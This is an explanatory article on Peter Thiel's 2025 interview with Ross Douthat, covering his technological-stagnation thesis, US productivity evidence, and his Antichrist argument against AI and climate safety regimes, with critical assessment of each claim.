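# Peter Thiel's 2025 interview with Ross Douthat: stagnation, AI safety and the Antichrist

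## The interview and the ideas behind it

On 26 June 2025 the New York Times released an interview in which the investor Peter Thiel told the columnist Ross Douthat that technology outside computing has advanced only slowly since about 1970. Thiel also argued that people frightened of nuclear war, climate change or artificial intelligence may come to accept a single world government. He likens such a government, or whoever runs it, to the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian prophecy rules before the end of the world. Thiel had been developing these arguments for years. The interview became famous because, when Douthat asked late in the conversation whether the human race should endure, Thiel hesitated before saying yes.

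### Thiel and Douthat

Thiel, born in 1967, earned degrees in philosophy and law at Stanford University. He co-founded the payments company PayPal and the data-analysis and defence firm Palantir, and he was the first outside investor in Facebook. He supported Donald Trump in 2016. Peter Robinson, who hosts an interview series for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, says Thiel helped launch several political careers, including that of JD Vance, now the US vice president.

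Douthat, who writes for the New York Times and describes himself as a conservative Catholic, already agreed with part of Thiel's argument before the interview. His book *The Decadent Society* (2020) begins with the moon landing of 1969 and treats the half-century since as a long loss of momentum. Lynch (2020) reports that Douthat defines decadence as a mixture of economic stagnation, decaying institutions and cultural exhaustion in a society that is still rich. Thiel reviewed the book warmly in *Back to the Future*, published in First Things. He agreed that progress had stalled and complained mainly that Douthat was too relaxed about it. The book ends by telling readers to pray and start work on a warp drive, which seemed to Thiel not serious enough about its subject.

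The two disagree more about causes, though it is hard to say how much. According to The New Atlantis' *Go West, Old Man*, another review of the book, Thiel mostly blames over-regulation, whereas Douthat thinks people have already made the easy discoveries and many of the hard ones. But in his own review, Thiel describes Douthat as rejecting that explanation as an excuse.

They differ more plainly on the Antichrist. In *Ross Douthat on Why Religion Makes More Sense Than You Think*, a January 2025 episode of Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Douthat about Thiel's fascination with the subject. Douthat replied that Thiel was the more apocalyptic of the two. His own working definition was comprehensive global rule by one power "dedicated to a false view of reality", and he said that recent candidates had risen quickly and then collapsed as rivals pushed back. He thought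 Barack Obama could have won an election for president of the world in 2008, but six months into the job was an ordinary politician with ordinary enemies. Douthat saw AI as a possible exception, which would amount to an Antichrist if it became as powerful as the most pessimistic forecasters expect, but he saw no evidence of such power yet.

### What they talked about

The conversation appeared on Douthat's podcast, *Interesting Times*. In *The Billionaires Are Abandoning Humanity*, published in The Nation the following Monday, Heer (2025) dates it to "last Thursday" and describes a long opening discussion of stagnation and politics. Thiel had hoped that Trump's first campaign would at least start an argument about why progress had stalled, but now called that hope "a preposterous fantasy".

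Cannon (2025), in *Peter Thiel Recognizes the Antichrist*, summarised the rest as a connected argument. Thiel argues that anxiety about growth has made Western societies averse to risk since the 1970s, and that regulation followed. Digital technology was one of the few areas to escape the slowdown. Transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the body, including death, falls short of the transformation that Christianity promises. A growing fear of catastrophe could lead to a totalitarian world order in the name of safety.

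Some of the coverage went beyond what Thiel said. Heer wrote that Thiel "refers to climate change activist Greta Thunberg as the Antichrist", and The New Republic's *What’s Up With Peter Thiel’s Obsession With the Antichrist?* said he had named her as a suspect. In the words Heer quotes, Thiel said he could imagine a Dr. Strangelove figure taking over the world in the seventeenth century, but that in our world "it's far more likely to be Greta Thunberg". His point was that a campaigner for safety could rise to world power today more easily than a weapons scientist, and the remark does not identify Thunberg as the Antichrist.

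### Existential risk and safetyism

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term roughly this meaning in 2002. The second half of the definition matters for Thiel's argument because it can include disasters that leave billions of people alive.

Speaking to Robinson in October 2024, Thiel listed the dangers people usually cite, including nuclear war, engineered bioweapons, AI-guided weapons and environmental damage. He said there was some truth in all of them, but criticised the people who worry about them for not being apocalyptic enough, since most focus on one danger and ignore the others. He added a totalitarian world government to the list because, he argued, nobody could reverse it. People can flee a national dictatorship to neighbouring countries, but under a world state,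 he said, "there would be no outside left".

He also thinks this last risk arises from the others. He told Douthat that people's "default political solution" to such dangers is one-world government. Lonsdale, a fellow founder of Palantir, quotes the remark in his essay *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*.

Safetyism is a critic's word for putting safety above other goods. Greg Lukianoff, a free-speech lawyer, and Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, popularized it in 2018 with *The Coddling of the American Mind*, a book about American universities. They meant a culture in which safety, including emotional comfort, had become a sacred value that people would no longer trade against anything else. Thiel often complains that the regulation of technology puts safety first in this way. He told Robinson that if the government regulated video games the way it regulates drugs, we would all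 still be playing Pong. The term implies that the caution is excessive, but a regulator accused of safetyism would answer that she has weighed the costs and found the danger larger.

### Antichrist, Armageddon and katechon

No single passage of the Bible contains the Antichrist as Thiel describes him. Christians assembled the figure from several books:

- **Daniel 7.** The prophet dreams of a terrifying beast with iron teeth, which eats its victims and tramples what remains.
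- **1 John.** The word "antichrist" occurs in the Bible only here and in 2 John. The author applies it to anyone who denies that Jesus is the Christ, and tells his readers that many antichrists have already come.
- **2 Thessalonians 2.** Paul writes that the end cannot come before the appearance of a "man of lawlessness", who sets himself above every object of worship and claims to be God. Christians have equated this man with the Antichrist since the Latin theologian Tertullian, according to Genealogies of Modernity's *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I*.
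- **Revelation 13.** A beast rises from the sea and all the people of the world worship it. The idea of worldwide rule comes mainly from this chapter.

Thiel uses "Antichrist" in both the plural and the singular sense. He told Robinson that the Antichrist can be a type, with Nero and perhaps Napoleon as examples, a system, such as communism, or one person, the last dictator of a world state. He added that one can take the prophecy seriously "without taking it completely literally", which is hard to reconcile with Heer's statement that Thiel reads it as a literal depiction. The Antichrist's imitation of Christ matters most to Thiel. Such a ruler would look like a great humanitarian and promise "peace and safety". The phrase comes from 1 Thessalonians 5:3, where Paul warns that sudden destruction falls on people just as they are saying it.

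Armageddon is the place in Revelation 16:16 where demonic spirits assemble the kings of the earth for battle. In ordinary speech it now means any final catastrophe, and Thiel uses it for destruction by nuclear weapons, AI or some other technology. In his reading of the Bible, the Antichrist comes before Armageddon because people fear Armageddon more. The world state then fails to prevent the catastrophe, despite its promise to do so.

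The katechon, the least familiar of the three, takes its name from a Greek word meaning "that which restrains" or "he who restrains". In 2 Thessalonians 2:6–7, it holds back the man of lawlessness until it is "taken out of the way". Paul does not say what it is, and the Church has never defined it. John Henry Newman, the nineteenth-century theologian, took it to be the existing framework of society and government. Thiel's examples include the better side of the Roman Empire, parts of the Catholic Church and Metternich, the Austrian statesman who helped restore order in Europe after Napoleon. He says such a restrainer works for a time, but not necessarily for all time.

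### Girard and Schmitt

Thiel got much of this from René Girard, a French literary scholar at Stanford, who held that people copy one another's desires, that this breeds rivalry, and that communities have kept the peace by turning on a scapegoat. From Girard he takes the view that apocalyptic prophecy predicts what humans, not God, will do once their weapons are powerful enough. He also adopts Girard's idea of an Antichrist who claims to outdo Christianity by delivering the peace and tolerance it promised but failed to bring.

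Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi Party, saw politics as a struggle against an existential enemy. He feared what the Schmitt scholar Wolfgang Palaver, quoted by Arc, calls "the satanic unification of the world". Thiel shares that fear and follows Schmitt in looking for the katechon among real states and movements. Arc says that Schmitt saw Hitler as the katechon, while Thiel gives that role to the anti-communism of the Cold War.

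In *From Philosophy to Power*, Leslie, who was in Girard's small Stanford reading group with Thiel in the 1990s, does not accept Thiel as Girard's intellectual heir. Leslie grants that Thiel is sincerely enthusiastic about Girard's theory and understands it, but argues that he reads Girard through much bleaker writers, including Schmitt. As a result, Leslie argues, Thiel treats violence as close to inevitable, while Girard left room for people to imitate one another's good conduct.

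### Before and after June 2025

Thiel had given talks on the Antichrist at Oxford in 2023, and later at Harvard and the University of Austin. His fullest public account before the Douthat interview came in two conversations with Robinson, both recorded on 8 October 2024. In the second, he built his argument around two early twentieth-century novels, as the Hoover Institution transcript shows.

Vladimir Solovyov's *A Short Story of the Antichrist* and Robert Hugh Benson's *Lord of the World* both describe a charismatic man who comes to rule the world, but neither explains how, beyond saying that he gives hypnotic speeches and people submit. Thiel calls this a plot hole and thinks the atomic bomb filled it in 1945. Readers in 1900 could not imagine a weapon that might end the world. Once such weapons existed, an ambitious ruler could offer protection from them, so Thiel says the Antichrist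 would take power by constantly talking about Armageddon.

Robinson then played a clip from a 1946 film about the atomic bomb whose message was "one world or none". Thiel answered that this is the choice between Antichrist and Armageddon in secular language. The secular wording makes a world government sound like the only alternative to annihilation. Thiel finds the religious wording more hopeful because it makes both outcomes sound terrible, which leads people to look for a third.

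He then said that one should worry about both dangers but "way more" about the Antichrist, "because no one's worried about it". Neglect is a reason to give a danger some attention, but we can infer little from it about how likely the danger is, and Thiel conceded that nobody knows how to put probabilities on any of these risks.

Thiel also made concessions in the 2024 conversations that are easy to miss in the coverage of 2025. He said that effective altruists, whose movement puts great weight on preventing catastrophe, were winning Silicon Valley's argument about AI because the technology has many dangerous corner cases and calls for real care. He told Robinson that the slowdown he deplores may have kept people alive, since the world might have destroyed itself by now if the technology of the 1960s had kept accelerating. His review of Douthat's book had ended on the same thought. He also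 called the United States a natural candidate for both katechon and Antichrist.

After the interview, Thiel lectured on the Antichrist in a number of closed sessions, which repeatedly leaked. ACTS 17 Collective, a Christian non-profit for technology workers, hosted the first series in San Francisco on four Mondays, 15, 22 and 29 September and 6 October 2025. Its programme, *The Antichrist*, lists Robinson as the questioner. Thiel spoke in Paris in January 2026, according to Tuddenham (2026) in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*. Bove (2026) reported in *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome* that a series planned for four days opened there on Sunday 15 March, with Italian politicians and Catholic writers already objecting. By July he had also published the argument in print twice, according to Fortune (2026). The Pamphleteer's *The Nashville Antichrist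 Lectures* lists the dates of the next series as 28 September and 5, 12 and 19 October 2026. The four evenings totalled about six hours, according to Motycka in *Thiel's 'Antichrist' Never Turns Up*.

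## Has technological progress stalled since 1970?

Thiel's fear of a world government rests partly on an older economic claim, which he made in "The End of the Future", an essay published by National Review on 3 October 2011. The essay opened with a passage from Revelation in which a rider on a black horse carries a pair of scales. *Is it the End of the Future?*, a response in the Stanford Review, the student newspaper Thiel founded, reprints the passage. Thiel's argument was more cautious than that opening. He wrote that technology had "fallen short in many domains" compared with what people had hoped for in the 1950s and 1960s. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Future and Its Enemies*, a review of his book *Zero to One*, quotes that line. Those hopes may have been unreasonable, so falling short of them does not prove that progress slowed, but Thiel has since claimed that it did.

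### What Thiel thinks slowed down

In The Harvard Salient's *Interview with Peter Thiel* (2026), Thiel points out that in 1967 the word "technology" covered rockets, supersonic aircraft, new medicines and the Green Revolution in farming as well as computers. Today it mostly means computers, and he thinks this is because progress now happens in fewer fields. His favourite example is travel. Ships, trains, cars and aircraft made it steadily faster over several centuries, until Concorde. Airlines retired Concorde in 2003, and airport security has made journeys slower still. He adds that life expectancy is rising more slowly than it did earlier in the twentieth century, and that young Americans expect to do worse than their parents.

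In an earlier Hoover Institution interview, Thiel called the computer and internet revolution "the one big exception" to stagnation, though he thought that even in San Francisco most people felt left behind by it. According to Complex's *Peter Thiel Hesitates When Asked if the Human Race Should Survive*, he similarly told Douthat that people talk only about AI because they implicitly recognise that "but for AI" there is "almost total stagnation".

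This view is no longer eccentric. The Scholar's Stage's *Has Technological Progress Stalled?* describes it as the starting point of "progress studies", a movement of writers and researchers who want to know what makes science and industry advance. Thiel told Douthat that he had debated it with Eric Schmidt of Google in 2012, the investor Marc Andreessen in 2013 and Jeff Bezos of Amazon in 2014. By his account, which Heer reports, all three disagreed with him then but have since moved some way towards his view.

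Thiel cares about growth for political reasons. If the economy stops growing, he told The Harvard Salient, people can get ahead only by taking from one another. He says American inequality rose much more after 1968 than between 1945 and 1968, although *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book commissioned by the Club of Rome, encouraged readers to expect a slower-growing world to be more equal. Inheritance matters little while most wealth has still to be created, but he expects it to decide how well today's young people do if stagnation continues. Government deficits and student loans also depend on growth that may not come.

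His interviewer objected that the economist Joseph Schumpeter had predicted nearly the opposite, that innovation would create losers who would then organise against capitalism. Thiel conceded that technology doesn't solve every problem and that some of it is dangerous, but he did not explain why Schumpeter was wrong. He also said only that stagnation "correlated" with inequality. Many economists attribute part of the rise in inequality to computers, which increased demand for educated workers. If they are right, the one technology that kept advancing helped cause the problem he blames on stagnation.

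### What happened to output per hour

Economists usually look at labour productivity, the value of goods and services produced per hour of work, adjusted for inflation. The best-known long series for the United States comes from Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he estimates that output per hour grew by 2.82% a year between 1920 and 1970, and by 1.62% a year between 1970 and 2014.

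The small gap becomes large when compounded over decades. Suppose an hour's work initially produces $10 of goods, and productivity then grows for fifty years.

- At 2.82% a year, output multiplies by 1.0282⁵⁰, or about 4.02, and the hour produces about $40.
- At 1.62% a year, it multiplies by 1.0162⁵⁰, or about 2.23, and the hour produces about $22.

The faster economy ends up about 80% more productive. It doubles its output per hour every 25 years, while the slower one needs 43.

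Gordon also estimates total factor productivity, the growth that remains after subtracting the contributions of extra machinery and better-educated workers. Economists treat it as the closest available measure of innovation. After 1970 it grew at barely a third of its pace over the previous half-century, so the slowdown is even larger by this measure.

These figures support Thiel on the main point. But Gordon puts growth in output per hour between 1870 and 1920 at 1.79% a year, close to the rate since 1970. Growth was exceptional in the fifty years before the moon landing, when electricity, the combustion engine, indoor plumbing and modern medicine all reached ordinary households, and Gordon doubts that anything could repeat it. On his account the slowdown is real, but it may be a return to the earlier rate rather than a failure that needs explaining.

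### Objections to the measure

National accounts value things at the price people pay, so a free map or encyclopedia on a phone adds very little to measured output. The accounts therefore understate output, but this can explain the slowdown only if the error grew after 1970. Statisticians also missed a great deal before then. For example, they counted a course of penicillin that could save a life as only a few dollars of output.

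Productivity is also only a rough guide to technology. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles the official US figures, lists capital investment, management and workers' effort among the other things that affect productivity in *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The headline series covers roughly three-quarters of the economy. It leaves out government, non-profit institutions and households, and therefore much of American medicine and university science.

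Thiel will accept plane speeds, cancer cures or income per head as a measure of progress, but he suspects that anyone who proposes something unmeasurable, such as happiness, "secretly" agrees with him about stagnation. That is a poor argument, since people may bring up happiness precisely because economic statistics omit it. His own measures can also miss progress. Airliners are no faster than in 1970, but they are much safer and use far less fuel per passenger.

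*Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel’s Myth of Stagnation* (2025), a University of Washington response to the interview, rejects Thiel's contrast between "bits", where he sees progress, and "atoms", where he does not. It argues that computing cannot be separated from the physical economy, because digital tools have changed logistics, energy use, farming and drug discovery.

If so, the gains ought to appear in factories. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, manufacturing productivity grew by only 0.1% a year from 2007 to 2019 and by 0.5% a year from late 2019 to mid-2026. Both rates are close to stagnation, which supports Thiel. But the same release puts average growth since 1987 at 2.1% a year, which implies a little under 4% a year between 1987 and 2007. Some of that growth came from the makers of computers and chips, which Thiel treats as an exception to stagnation. Even so, the stall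 in American manufacturing productivity dates from about 2007, long after 1970.

### More researchers for the same growth

Another way to test the thesis is to ask how much research it takes to keep growth going. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, did this for the whole US economy and for particular products, industries and firms. Bloom and his co-authors begin with an identity:

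economic growth = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity here means percentage growth per "effective" researcher. The economists calculate the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker.

Bloom and colleagues' clearest case is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's Law. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributes about an eighteenth as much growth. For the economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues estimate that research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the country would have to double its research effort that often to keep growth constant.

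Thiel makes a cruder version of the same calculation. He told The Harvard Salient that universities now produce about 100 times as many PhDs as in the 1920s, the decade of quantum mechanics and penicillin. He reasons that even if science advances as fast now as it did then, the average scientist must be 99% less productive.

Both calculations depend on what counts as a constant amount of progress. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on an earlier version of the study, asks why a constant percentage should be the benchmark. One doubling in the early 1970s added a few thousand transistors to a chip, while a recent one adds billions. Today's researchers are therefore far more productive than their predecessors if progress is measured in transistors, but far less productive if it is measured in doublings.

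The percentage is probably the better measure for living standards, because an extra thousand dollars means less to a rich person than to a poor one. But it also makes the finding less discouraging about science than the paper's title suggests. Researchers may be discovering as much as ever, while each discovery adds a smaller percentage to an already large economy. Another weakness of Thiel's 99% figure is that it relies on the assumption that the hundredth person to take a doctorate is as gifted as the first.

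### Hippies, regulators or harder ideas

Thiel concedes that the cause is harder to establish than the slowdown. In the Harvard Salient interview he calls such questions "over-determined" and separates a "nature" explanation, in which scientists have already made the easy discoveries, from a "nurture" explanation, in which the culture changed. He prefers the nurture explanation, saying that people became averse to risk and science became "feminized, bureaucratic, and regulated". Heer quotes him as telling Douthat that Woodstock began three weeks after the moon landing and "that's when progress stopped and the hippies won".

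The joke reflects a more serious argument that the atomic bomb made people wonder whether science was a trap, because the same knowledge could heat a city or destroy one. This fear, which Thiel also sees as a route to world government, took about 25 years to affect growth. He explains the delay by saying that children raised on Dr. Seuss instead of Tintin and the Hardy Boys grew up with less desire to go to the moon. But the oldest baby boomers were only in their mid-twenties when growth slowed in the early 1970s, and older people ran the laboratories, companies and government agencies.

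Thiel is more persuasive about particular industries. He argues that nuclear power declined because India used imported reactor technology to build a bomb, which it tested in 1974, and that the real purpose of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is to prevent proliferation. Congress created the commission in 1974 largely to separate the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion. Thiel also exaggerates when he says that "basically no" reactor designs have won approval in almost fifty years. The commission has certified several, including the AP1000, which now runs at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. But American utilities have finished very few new reactors in recent decades, and Thiel identifies a real obstacle when he complains that a reactor can take 15 years to build instead of two.

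Thiel blames the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for stagnation in medicine, and he would drop the requirement for double-blind trials, in which neither doctor nor patient knows who is taking the real drug. He describes investing in psychedelic medicines because he expected that patients would always know whether they had taken one, which would defeat the blinding. He says the FDA saw through the plan and became stricter about side effects. He presents this as obstruction, but it also shows why the agency insists on blind trials, since without them companies could sell more drugs but nobody could be sure how many worked.

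Thiel also criticises how governments fund science. In the 1950s and 1960s, by his account, one official at the defence research agency DARPA could give money to twenty talented people he knew. Formal applications and peer review replaced this in the 1970s, and unconventional scientists found it harder to get funding. He says that only about 2% of grants from the National Institutes of Health now go to scientists under 40.

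A simpler explanation for the slowdown is that ideas get harder to find. Thiel resists it because it feels "self-serving": people who failed would rather blame fate than themselves. But an explanation can be self-serving and still true. Chipmaking belongs to the part of the economy that he says escaped the slowdown, and chipmakers don't need FDA approval to shrink a transistor, yet the research needed for each doubling of chip density still rose 18-fold. The wider decline in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measure also starts in the 1930s, well before the counterculture. Regulation may still have contributed, because a rule that makes every drug trial larger would also lower measured research productivity, but some of the decline would have happened without it.

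Heer attacks the cultural explanation from the left. He writes that Richard Nixon won, not the hippies, and was followed by Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher, who cut taxes and deregulated. If those policies were the cure, the slowdown should have ended. He prefers the accounts of the historians Eric Hobsbawm and Robert Brenner, who describe a "long downturn" after the early 1970s, when innovation and growth slowed across the main capitalist countries. American elites responded to falling profits by strengthening finance and moving industry abroad.

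This is evidence against any claim that less government is enough to restore growth. It is weaker evidence against Thiel's examples, because deregulation in those decades mostly affected industries such as airlines, finance and telecommunications, and left the approval rules for reactors and medicines largely in place. Alexander Stern objects in Commonweal that technology investors owe their fortunes to deregulation and have little reason to feel persecuted. Even if he is right, Thiel could use the point himself, because the industry that governments left alone is the one that grew. Comparing industries this way cannot settle much for either side. Governments regulate reactors and drugs heavily because these products can kill people, and they would take longer to develop than software under any rules.

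### Whether AI has ended the slowdown

Thiel's hopes for AI in June 2025 were modest. He told Douthat that society should try AI because "the alternative is nothing at all", according to Complex, and compared it with the internet, without which things might have been worse. Gordon credits computers and the internet with a revival of US productivity that began in the mid-1990s and faded after about ten years. An AI boom of the same size would be welcome but would not restore the growth of the 1950s. In 2026 Thiel spoke to The Harvard Salient of an "AI revolution" but still discussed what would happen "if the stagnation continues".

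US labour productivity has grown 2.2% a year since late 2019, according to the official figures of 5 November reported in Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The table compares this with earlier periods. Gordon's estimates cover the whole economy and the official ones cover only non-farm businesses, so small differences between them mean little.

| Period | Source | Growth in output per hour, a year | Multiple after 50 years at that rate |
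|---|---|---|---|
| 1870–1920 | Gordon | 1.79% | 2.4 |
| 1920–1970 | Gordon | 2.82% | 4.0 |
| 1970–2014 | Gordon | 1.62% | 2.2 |
| 2007–2019 | Bureau of Labor Statistics | 1.5% | 2.1 |
| 2019–2026 | Times of Oman | 2.2% | 3.0 |

The recent rate is about the same as the average since 1947, which includes the slow decades. It is roughly halfway between Gordon's two rates.

It is hard to say how much of this improvement comes from AI. It began in late 2019, three years before the release of ChatGPT, and has not sped up as the models have got better. In the slightly broader business sector, productivity rose by 3.0% in 2024, 2.2% in 2025 and 2.1% in the year to mid-2026. Reuters' *US third-quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* (2026) reported a jump of 4.9%, at an annual rate, in the third quarter of 2025 alongside heavy business investment in AI. But growth fell back over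 the next two quarters, and buying AI equipment does not show that businesses are producing more with it. The economists interviewed for Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) attributed the recent strength to rising output and slow growth in hours worked, after a year of weak hiring, and did not mention AI.

Thiel's "basic" intuition is that real progress should also raise incomes, and the record on incomes is poor. Workers' share of output was about 53% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, and hourly pay after inflation had risen by only 1.0% in a year. The outlook is better by another of his tests, the presence of Luddites, who want to destroy machines. He told The Harvard Salient that they are a sign of health in one respect, because they appear only where machines are really replacing people.

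Research has moved much faster than the economy, above all in mathematics, where progress is now too fast to call stagnation. A month before the interview, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, its AI system, had found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications. The method Volker Strassen published in 1969, the year Thiel says progress stopped, needs 49. AI systems have since gone much further, proving results that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades.

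A proof is unusual, however, because it needs nothing from the physical world. It is finished once someone has checked it, and it may add nothing to measured output for years. A new drug still has to go through trials in which doctors wait to see whether patients improve, however quickly a computer designed the molecule. Driverless cars also took many years to get from demonstration to public service. A robot car from Stanford won a 132-mile desert race in 2005, but Waymo did not open a fully driverless taxi service to the general public until 2020, in Phoenix. It has since expanded city by city.

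AI may therefore help to settle the argument about what caused the slowdown. If growth slowed because ideas became harder to find, machines that do research should speed it up again, either by adding to the number of researchers in Bloom's equation or by making each one more productive. But Thiel told The Harvard Salient that there are already "a decent number of pretty good ideas out there" and that the difficult part is getting them past the regulators. If he is right, AI could produce many discoveries while reactors, medicines and transport improve about as slowly as before.

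## Would a global safety regime lead to tyranny?

Thiel complains that American regulators are slow, but he worries more about their reach. In *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist*, d'Ancona quotes him telling Douthat that the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in effect regulate drugs and reactors worldwide, because other countries defer to them. He fears that a global regime for AI or the climate would go much further and end in a government that nobody could leave or overthrow.

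In brief, his argument runs as follows:

1. The dangers of nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and AI are real.
2. People look to world government for protection. In the Hoover Institution (2024) interview, Thiel said that getting everyone on the planet to ride a bicycle might stop climate change, but would be a move from the frying pan into the fire.
3. A totalitarian world state would be permanent, and so a catastrophe in itself.
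4. Fear of Armageddon would bring it to power.
5. The Antichrist of our time would therefore resemble Greta Thunberg more than Dr. Strangelove, the weapons scientist in Stanley Kubrick's film.

The conclusion describes a type of person, not Thunberg herself, although d'Ancona writes that Thiel thinks she "might well be" the Antichrist.

The weakest part of Thiel's argument is the claim that frightened people turn to world government. Covid frightened most of the world in 2020, and governments restricted ordinary life more tightly than most had ever done in peacetime, but they acted separately. Many closed their borders to their neighbours, and nearly all had lifted the restrictions within three years. The World Health Organization could only advise. When its members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, they wrote into it that the organisation has no power to order lockdowns.

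Thiel told Robinson that the American measures during the pandemic were roughly right for a bioweapon. He suspects that Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known adviser at the time, really feared one. Thiel could reply that an actual bioweapon would kill far more people and make the survivors accept far more control. That may be true, but it is a guess about a disaster worse than any we have seen.

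### "One world or none"

Thiel developed the argument with Sam Wolfe in *Voyages to the End of the World*, published in First Things in 2025. They read four works of fiction as a long debate about whether science will bring on the Antichrist or hold him back.

In Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1626), sailors discover an island whose scientists can do almost anything. Thiel and Wolfe argue that Joabin, a wise islander who befriends the narrator, is the Antichrist and secretly runs the island, and that the island is preparing to conquer the world. On their reading, Bacon's Antichrist loves science. Jonathan Swift answered Bacon in *Gulliver's Travels* by making scientists ridiculous or cruel.

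Thiel and Wolfe think the atomic bomb made people want to end science, because science could now destroy the world. They cite "One World or None", the 1946 film that Robinson had shown Thiel, in which the narrator demands worldwide control of atomic energy. They also quote the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who agreed that there could be no permanent peace without world government.

Thiel and Wolfe take their modern Antichrist from the comic *Watchmen* (1986–87). Adrian Veidt, a billionaire industrialist and self-declared pacifist, drops a fake alien on New York and kills millions of people. The United States and the Soviet Union, which were heading towards nuclear war, instead form a world government against the supposed invaders. The story ends soon afterwards, which makes the bargain look tempting. Thiel and Wolfe prefer Eiichiro Oda's *One Piece*, a Japanese comic that shows what people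 lose under such a peace. It is set eight centuries into the rule of a World Government that suppresses old technology and orders the death of a scientist who reveals it.

They say that a Christian asked to choose between Antichrist and Armageddon replies "Neither" and prays for "new miracles, new technologies, and strange new possibilities". This answer is attractive, but it isn't a policy, because they don't explain which technology would stop an engineered virus, or what to do if it arrives too late. Veidt is also an awkward example for Thiel. He is a rich technologist with a secret laboratory, much closer to Strangelove than to Thunberg, and the invasion he warns of is a hoax, whereas Thiel accepts that the dangers are real.

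History is better evidence for "Neither" than the comics are. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and there is no world state. But treaties helped prevent nuclear war. Thiel and Wolfe say that John F. Kennedy revived the one-world idea in a speech at American University in 1963. Two months later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a ban on most nuclear tests, and all three remained as sovereign as before. Luck also helped, as Thiel recognised when he asked Robinson whether the 1962 confrontation between Kennedy and Khrushchev would have ended well every time.

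### The lectures and the second essay

Thiel became more specific in his San Francisco lectures in September 2025. According to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer*, he said in the opening lecture that the Antichrist of this century is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", and "someone like Greta or Eliezer". Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned for two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* reports that in the second lecture Thiel called Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who "argue for world government to stop science".

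The Week's *Religion* distinguishes the Antichrist from the legionnaires, the activists who would help to create the world government that the Antichrist would then use. The activists could do this with good intentions. Thiel also ruled some people out as the Antichrist. He called Bill Gates "very, very awful" but incapable of the role, according to Newser's *Peter Thiel Has Thoughts on the Antichrist* (2025), and thought Joe Biden and Xi Jinping lacked the charisma.

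Yudkowsky wants to stop one technology, and Bostrom has spent much of his career arguing that technology could give people far longer and better lives, so "stop all science" is a poor description of what they want. Thiel knows Yudkowsky's work well, since he began funding Yudkowsky's institute in 2005 and helped him launch the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, in 2006.

Thiel's idea of a world state also became looser. In the third lecture he described tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions as an "Antichrist-like system", and complained that it had become "quite difficult to hide one's money". That system consists mostly of national laws and agreements between governments, with the US Treasury at its centre. It can be oppressive without being a world government. Almost any international cooperation would count as a step towards the Antichrist if this system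 does.

Tuddenham reports that in Nashville a year later, Thiel accused Barack Obama and Pope Leo XIV, who had just devoted an encyclical to AI, of using AI's unpopularity to make themselves popular. He said the pope wanted to distract from the Church's sexual abuse scandals. He also said that effective altruism "has brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI", two years after telling Robinson that effective altruists were winning the argument. None of these accusations bears on whether AI is dangerous or whether regulating it would lead to tyranny.

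Some coverage has made Thiel's written work sound more like his lectures than it is. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the Antichrist of Thiel and Wolfe's second essay as a technocrat who builds "harmonized regulatory regimes" and uses the risks of AI and climate change to justify his power. The essay itself, *The Pope and the Antichrist* (First Things, 2026), contains no such figure and mentions AI only once, in a list of dangers that frighten young people.

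The essay is mostly about Pope Benedict XVI. Thiel and Wolfe think he believed he was living in the end times but only hinted at it until he was old. They argue that he saw the Antichrist in Hans Küng, a liberal theologian who had taught alongside him at Tübingen. Küng hoped that a "World Ethos", a set of moral principles shared by all religions, would bring peace among nations. Given his lectures, Thiel might extend this argument to rules for AI, but he and Wolfe do not do so in the essay.

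### Whether safety writers forgot about tyranny

Totalitarian world government was on the list of existential risks long before Thiel proposed adding it. In his 2002 paper "Existential Risks", Bostrom, whom Thiel calls a legionnaire, lists the risk that a misguided world government permanently halts technological progress. One of his examples is a religious or ecological movement that comes to dominate the world and uses advanced surveillance to prevent any revolt, which is close to Thiel's scenario.

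In "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), the libertarian economist Bryan Caplan argued that totalitarian states have usually softened because new leaders lost faith in the system or because the population could see that freer countries were richer. A world government would have no freer neighbours, and better surveillance could help it keep out reformers. Caplan warned that exaggerated fears of disaster might become the excuse for such a government. He guessed that there was a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government arising in the next thousand years and lasting at least a thousand more. *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, counts a dystopia from which humanity can't recover as an existential catastrophe.

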